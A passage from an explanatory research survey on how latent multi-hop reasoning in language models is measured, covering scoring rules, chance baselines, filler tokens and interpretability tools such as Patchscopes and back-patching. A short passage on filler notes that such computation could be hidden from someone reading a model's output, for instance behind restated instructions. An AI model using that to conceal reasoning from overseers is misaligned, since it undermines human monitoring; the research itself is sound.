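Developers train chat models to give helpful replies, and these models often explain before they answer. When Shi retrained Qwen2.5 7B on facts it could already recall, the original model often wrote out its reasoning, while the retrained versions gave short answers. A simple comparison would have credited the original with latent reasoning for steps it had written down. Shi therefore began every prompt in this experiment with the same four examples of direct answers. A second language model then marked a reply correct only if its first answer was right and the bridge (the intermediate answer) did not appear before it.

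Some models reason in writing even when the prompt tells them not to. Balesni and colleagues left models such as OpenAI's o-series out of their tests on real facts because they could not always suppress this reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro has the same problem, but the January 2026 study tested it by writing the start of each reply and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt, which made the model reason in writing much less often. This unusual setup may have lowered the score. However, the score would be too high if the service that relayed the replies sometimes left out the model's written reasoning.

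A small leak matters more when the score is low. If a model writes out its steps in 2% of replies and gets all of those right, those replies hardly affect a score of 60% but could account for all of a score of 2%.

A tight limit on output length can stop a model from writing out intermediate steps, but it can also cut off the answer. In Shi's main tests, the models could write only ten tokens. This was unfair to BRACE, a training method that describes an entity whenever it is the bridge, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". Models trained this way put a description before every name, so they could reach the limit before they reached the name. Qwen2.5's accuracy with BRACE rose from 25% to 36% when Shi allowed 64 tokens and scored the first sentence. Llama 3 and Qwen3 showed similar gains.

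Shi attributes the 11-point rise under a longer limit to answers that the shorter limit had cut off. This probably explains most of the gain, since only the first sentence counted. But Shi does not report how many of those sentences also named the bridge, so some of the gain could come from leaked reasoning.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Shi's default rule accepted a reply if a valid name for the answer appeared anywhere in it. The models also got each question in two wordings, and a question counted as correct if they answered either wording correctly. With Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 63% of the questions in one wording and 48% in the other, so this rule raised its score to 71%.

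The strict rule required the answer in the first clause of the reply. It also rejected replies that named the bridge or the answer that had been correct before the edit.

| Accuracy, default → strict | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% → 35% | 51% → 30% | 52% → 37% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% → 15% | 30% → 11% | 30% → 21% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% → 50% | 62% → 45% | 63% → 53% |

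The order of the methods stays the same on all three models, so the finding that LEGIBLE helps does not depend on lenient scoring. But the scoring rule does change the absolute level, with Qwen2.5 combining the facts in either 71% or 50% of cases.

Replies that gave both the old and the new answer also failed, so not all of the lost answers were cases of written reasoning. But fine-tuned models tend to write the bridge. Those trained with ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE gave it as the answer in 25% to 56% of their errors. If allowed a longer reply, a model could continue from "Latvia" to "Latvian", and a lenient scorer would count this as latent reasoning.

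Allowing longer replies is not enough to make a model name the bridge. Shi allowed 50 tokens on Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic questions, but rejecting replies that named the bridge lowered Llama 3's score with LEGIBLE only from 49% to 47%. The models had trained on the benchmark's own question-and-answer conversations, which probably taught them to reply briefly.

### Ability that accuracy does not show

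Strict scoring can also turn correct answers into failures. A scorer that accepts only "Yoko Ono" will reject "Ono". If the bridge is "Latvia", a program that rejects any reply containing that name will also reject the correct answer "Latvian". For their tests on real facts, Balesni and colleagues avoided exact matching by having GPT-4o compare each reply with the expected answer and ignore differences in style, grammar and punctuation. Such a judge needs a separate instruction to check for the bridge, because a reply that names Lennon before Ono also contains the right answer.

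A prompt can hide a model's ability. In the January 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 65% of questions that required adding two recalled numbers, with no examples in the prompt. Repeating the question five times in the prompt raised this to 85%. The author does not know why. Someone who had stated each question only once would have attributed the missing 20 points to a lack of ability.

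Accuracy also depends only on the model's top answer. Suppose a model initially gives each of 243 cities a probability of 1/243. After training, it gives the correct city a probability of 1/20 but a wrong one 1/10. Its accuracy on that question is zero, even though the loss has fallen from 5.5 to 3.0.

In Balesni and colleagues' test with ten other couples in each training document, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was at chance, but its loss was lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had learned something, even if it had learned only which cities appeared in the same document as the person in the question.

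When a commercial model does not reveal its probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question many times. In the January 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.5 got the same question wrong in all 128 attempts. The question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). The model's probability of answering correctly is therefore unlikely to be above about 2%, but 128 attempts are too few to distinguish 1% from zero.

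### Choosing a chance level

Whether a score is above chance depends on what kind of guessing the experimenter assumes. Suppose again that the United States is the answer to 30 of a test's 100 questions, and that there are 40 possible answers.

| Baseline | How to calculate it | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 divided by the number of possible answers | 2.5% | Some answers are more common than others |
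| Most common answer | Share of questions with that answer | 30% | Clues in the question |
| Shuffled answers | Compare the model's replies with answers to other questions | 30% for a model that always says "the United States" | Clues in the question |

A model that always names the United States scores 30%, which is 12 times the random baseline but exactly equal to the other two baselines. Shuffling has the advantage of adjusting to the answers the model tends to give, and it works for loss as well as accuracy.

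When a test mixes several kinds of question, shuffling the answers can pair a question that asks for a city with an answer that is a year. The model will then favour the true answer simply because it is a city. An experimenter can prevent this by shuffling only among questions of the same kind. The problem does not arise in the experiment with Russ, Hay and Showing, where every answer is a city.

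Restricting the model to a list of valid answers makes the random baseline easy to calculate and prevents most written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues did this with their open models and still rejected replies that contained the bridge. The restriction also raises the chance level, because a model that would otherwise have given an invalid answer must pick one from the list and will sometimes be right.

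Another approach is to design the questions so that guessing seldom works. In the January 2026 set, always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The author applied the same limit to the intermediate values, because a model can also reach the right answer by guessing a common intermediate value. Claude 3.5 Haiku's very low two-hop score suggests this worked, since that model is presumably a decent guesser.

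An experimenter who invents the facts can measure guessing directly by asking the questions before teaching the facts, as Shi did with the semi-synthetic questions. The measured guessing rate includes correct answers that come from hints in names or from clues the experimenter has not thought of.

### Extra tokens with no content

An experimenter can insert filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These tokens contain no information about the problem, but the model processes each one through all its layers. It can therefore work on the question at those positions and use the results when it produces the answer.

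Filler lets a model do more work in parallel, but not a longer sequence of steps than a single pass allows. If the model retrieves "John Lennon" at layer 20 of a filler position, later positions can use that result only from layer 21 upward. If the model wrote "John Lennon" instead, the name would enter the next pass at the first layer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, cites tests in which two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler as effectively as written reasoning on certain tasks, but only with special training. The paper left open whether larger models would benefit.

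Filler text in a prompt can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't been trained to use it. In the January 2026 study, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions when the prompt included a count to 300 before the answer, compared with 46% and 18% without it. Counting also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

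*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar gains in large open models. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Name a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
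| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations, so its scores in the last row are not comparable with DeepSeek's. The figures are for filler lengths that worked well, which slightly inflates the gains, but most are too large for this to explain. The exception is DeepSeek's 3-point gain on two recalled facts. Filler doesn't help every large model on every task. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on letters and not at all on addition.

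Two of the study's checks make it unlikely that a longer prompt helps for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, and on the task with one recalled fact, scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Better recall can't be the whole explanation either, because some of the largest gains were on the equations, which contain all the numbers the model needs.

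The researchers also tested whether the model uses what it computes at the filler positions. They gave DeepSeek V3 pairs of problems that added the same number to different recalled facts, then copied its stored results at the filler positions from one problem into the other. With 100 dots as filler, the model switched to the other problem's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer's typical rank among the possible next tokens rose from 96th to 11th. Because the dots were identical in both problems, the change must have come from the hidden computation.

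Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself. It solved 29% of the equations with no filler, 39% after writing 25 dots, and 46% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it followed the format. In about 1% of attempts, it ignored the instruction and reasoned in words.

Balesni and colleagues describe filler as an intermediate case between CoT and no-CoT. Under the definition used here, a gain from filler counts as latent reasoning because the model combines facts or steps without writing them down. Brauer and colleagues found some support for this in the equations. The intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in much the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, whereas with written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They caution that this was a visual comparison on one task.

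Scores with and without filler measure different things. Gemini 3 Pro's 46% without filler is the score to use for judging what a model can do when it must answer at once. The 60% with filler is more relevant to what a model could hide from someone reading its output, because the reader would see only numbers.

A model might not need filler as conspicuous as dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* points out that filler could be placeholder text or the question repeated back. An agent that restates its instructions before acting would look ordinary and might gain the same room for extra computation. Scrambled sequences gave weaker results, which suggests that some texts would work better than others. The tests so far cover mainly dots, counting, the alphabet and repeated questions.

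## Looking inside the model for evidence of reasoning

Even after filtering, a correct answer can come from a shortcut. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states (usually only the developer, for commercial models) can look for more direct evidence of reasoning. If a model gets from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono through John Lennon, the network should represent Lennon somewhere, and its answer should depend on that representation.

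Showing that the bridge is readable is separate from showing that the model uses it. The bridge is readable if a tool can recover "John Lennon" from the hidden states. The model uses the bridge if changing it changes the answer, so that replacing Lennon with another singer changes the answer to that singer's spouse.

### Why a readable bridge is not enough

A model may represent Lennon just because the question describes him, and still answer "Ono" from a direct link between her and the song. Lennon would then be readable from the model's internal state without contributing to the answer.

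Ye and colleagues found a clear case of this in their small model. Early in training, when the model had memorised its training data but could answer hardly any new two-hop questions, the logit lens already revealed the bridge 92% of the time for practised first hops. This rose to 99% after the model learned to combine those facts. The early result is to be expected, because learning a single fact already trains the hidden state at that position to produce the bridge's name.

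To test whether the model uses the bridge, the researchers moved the hidden state that should contain it into a question with a different subject and different relations. Suppose the state comes from the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and goes into one about the birthplace of the performer of "Thriller". If the model answers "Liverpool", it has taken Lennon from the inserted state and looked up his birthplace. The state can't have carried over "Liverpool" as a finished answer, because the original question asked for a spouse. The transfer almost never worked during memorisation, but it worked once the model could answer new questions.

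Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite check on a similar model. They replaced the bridge's state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact, which should leave the answer unchanged. The answer stayed the same more often as the model got better at new questions. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model's answers did depend on that position.

### Bridges that come too late

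Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge in six large pretrained models using a method from *Patchscopes* (2024), in which a language model puts a hidden state into words. For the "Imagine" question, they took the state at the end of the song's title and inserted it in place of an "x" at the end of a second prompt. That prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, so the model tends to continue with the name and description of whatever the inserted state represents.

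The researchers compared questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong even though they could supply each of the two facts separately. The table's last column shows how many wrong answers the researchers could correct by moving a hidden state to an earlier layer.

| Model | Bridge readable: right / wrong answers | Average layer where it first appears: right / wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
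|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% |

In several models, the bridge was about as readable when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. Even the correct final answer was readable at the end of the question in 33% to 65% of cases where the model then gave a different answer.

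Biran and colleagues think many of the failures occur because the bridge appears too late. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge appeared around layer 9 and the final answer around layer 13 or 14. When it answered wrongly, the bridge did not appear until around layer 12. By then, they suggest, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop. The delay was not consistent across models. It was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

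If the model identifies the bridge entity too late, giving it more layers should help. The researchers therefore copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, a procedure they call back-patching. Doing this at the end of the first-hop phrase corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

As in Dai and colleagues' copying experiment, that range is generous because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. If each of the 496 pairs in a 32-layer model had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, about 39% of questions would count as corrected. The real attempts are not independent, so luck probably explains less than this. But nobody could achieve these rates without knowing in advance which layers to choose for each question.

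*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the paper behind SOCRATES, applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, using questions for which the model knew both facts. Patchscopes could read the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This matches the best models' much higher scores on country questions and suggests that models often fail on year questions because they never retrieve the year.

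Patchscopes itself could produce some of this difference. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that the tool often generates random text from early layers, which tends to mention common names such as countries. Such text is much more likely to contain the right country than the right year by chance. Counting how often the tool names a wrong country or a wrong year would show how large this effect is.

### Two routes to one answer

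In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built an approximate copy of the network from "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas, and traced which features activated which others leading to the answer, "Austin".

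One route went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another went straight from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same question.

The researchers then changed the features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model output "Sacramento". This meets the stricter standard because the answer changed to match the bridge.

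The Dallas example shows that both routes can operate together, but not how often they do or how much each normally contributes. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is stronger than switching them off and could override a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

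If both routes can contribute to the same answer, whether the model reasoned or memorised it is a matter of degree. A model scores every possible next word by adding up contributions from many parts of the network. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score and the direct route adds 2. If an experimenter blocks one route, whether the model still answers "Austin" depends on the score of the strongest wrong answer.

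| Strongest wrong answer | Both routes | Only through Texas | Only direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| 2.5 points | Austin | Austin | Wrong |
| 4 points | Austin | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first row, removing Texas leaves the answer unchanged, so a test based only on the answer would wrongly indicate that the model did not use the bridge, which supplied most of the score. In the last row, the answer depends on both routes, so neither label fits. Measuring how far the probability of "Austin" falls is more informative than checking whether the answer changes.

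A model may still reason when a question allows a shortcut, so the extra correct answers on unfiltered questions, compared with filtered ones, do not necessarily all come from shortcuts alone.

### Whether the hops follow the layers

The idea that the bridge entity appears in the lower layers and the answer in the higher ones is based largely on two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this idea on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The main analysis covered questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each of the single-fact questions that make it up.

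The researchers used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer where the first bridge was readable at the end of the subject's name, and the earliest layer where the answer was readable at the end of the question. If the model completes the hops in layer order, the bridge should be readable at an earlier layer than the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Its last column includes only questions where both the bridge and the answer were readable.

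| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Answer appeared before the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The paper concludes that models don't work through a chain one hop at a time. In its account, early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. It expresses the probability of an answer as a sum over routes:

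P(e_n | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(e_n | π, x)

Here x is the question, e_n is the answer, and π is a route to the answer, such as reasoning through each bridge or recalling the answer directly. On this account, back-patching may work by strengthening direct recall rather than by giving the model more layers in which to use a bridge it found late.

The evidence for a reversed order is weaker than the 70% figure suggests. With four hops, the answer came an average of 1.4 layers before the bridge. That gap shrank to 0.2 layers when the researchers kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to the question. In GPT-J, the answer still came about four layers after the bridge.

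The researchers also tested whether early recall affects the answer by disrupting individual hidden states and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the end of the question had a larger effect than disrupting the subject, but in Llama 3 it had a much smaller effect. Llama 3 also shows the reversal most clearly, even though early recall seems to matter least in that model.

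A shortcut would also produce an early answer, and the study did not exclude questions whose subject and answer appear together in text. Its results are a good reason not to assume that every model completes every chain in layer order, but they do not show that models reach the answer first on questions without shortcuts.

### When accuracy rises and reasoning weakens

An experimenter can also test whether a model uses a chain of steps by changing the question so that a different chain is correct. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) did this throughout training in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. Their task, ProsQA, describes a network of links in a set of statements and asks which of two candidates is reachable from a starting point. In 405 problems, they edited the links so that the other candidate became correct, which means a model that follows the links should switch its answer. They confirmed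 each change with a search program.

They trained GPT-2 with COCONUT, which replaced its written steps with latent ones, one at a time. During the stages with two and then three replaced steps, accuracy on the original problems rose from 73% to 91%, while the share of the model's correct answers that switched after the edit fell from 70% to 28%. In the version that did best on validation problems, the share was 17%, compared with 73% for a model trained to write out its steps.

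Replacing written steps appears to have caused the fall. When the model moved to three replaced steps, the fall was largest on three-step problems, which no longer had any written steps. When the researchers delayed this move by six epochs, the fall came six epochs later. A late version of the model was right on 97% of problems whose edits left the answer unchanged but on only 21% of those whose edits changed it, so confusion about edited problems does not explain the fall.

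Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent hidden states with noise. As training went on, this changed fewer answers on ProsQA and on school mathematics problems with two answer options, but more answers on mathematics problems where the model had to produce the number itself. Latent steps may therefore matter more when the model cannot choose from a short list, although the two versions of the mathematics task used separately trained models.

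Training each latent state to predict the first token of the replaced step's result raised the final share of switched answers from 10% to 30%, so the loss of responsiveness is partly avoidable. These models have at most about a billion parameters and received special training, so the results do not show that ordinary language models become less responsive as they improve.

### How the tools mislead

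A tool that uses a language model to read hidden states can report facts that come from the reading model instead of the states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a reading model on facts about invented people but did not train the model whose states it read on those facts. An accurate tool should have found none of them. Patchscopes, one such tool, produced them 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. It gets many tries at each question, so luck may account for some of this, but a second method that gets only one try still scored 12% to 45%. The reading model had apparently identified the names and supplied the facts from its own training.

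The same error can occur with two-hop questions. In Biran and colleagues' experiments, each model decoded its own hidden states, and it could recall who performed "Imagine". If an early state encodes only that the question is about the performer of that song, the model can work out "John Lennon" while decoding it. Patchscopes would then show a bridge that the original run produced only in a later layer, or never. The exact layer numbers in both Biran and colleagues' study and *Layer-Order Inversion* are therefore uncertain.

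The logit lens avoids this problem because it reads a state without further processing, but it can miss a bridge that is present. It detects only words the model is about to output, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* concludes that the second hop instead uses the bridge as an entity the model has read. Biran and colleagues report that Patchscopes could read bridges from early layers where the logit lens did not yet rank them among the most likely words, although Patchscopes may have computed some of these bridges itself.

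Patchscopes can also miss information. When Li and colleagues taught invented facts only to the model under study, both reading methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. The methods read only layers 1 to 15, and the model may not have retrieved some of the facts by then. Still, a bridge like Hay exists only in the fine-tuning data, so a reader model that has not learned about Hay could fail to detect it.

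Experiments that change the hidden states can mislead in different ways. Inserting the correct bridge can restore the second hop, as in Shi's patching experiment, but this shows only what the later layers can do when given the correct bridge, which may differ from what they did in the original run. Removing the bridge may have no effect if the model can reach the same answer by another route or also stores the bridge at another position.

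The result can also depend on what replaces the original state. Jin and colleagues tested a model with about a billion parameters trained with CODI, another method for latent reasoning. Setting its latent states to zero changed 37% of its answers, while replacing them with noise changed 1.4% and with average states 0.4%. A researcher who tried only averages would conclude that the latent states hardly matter. The large effect of zeros might suggest that the model relies on those states, but the zeros may simply have disrupted the network.
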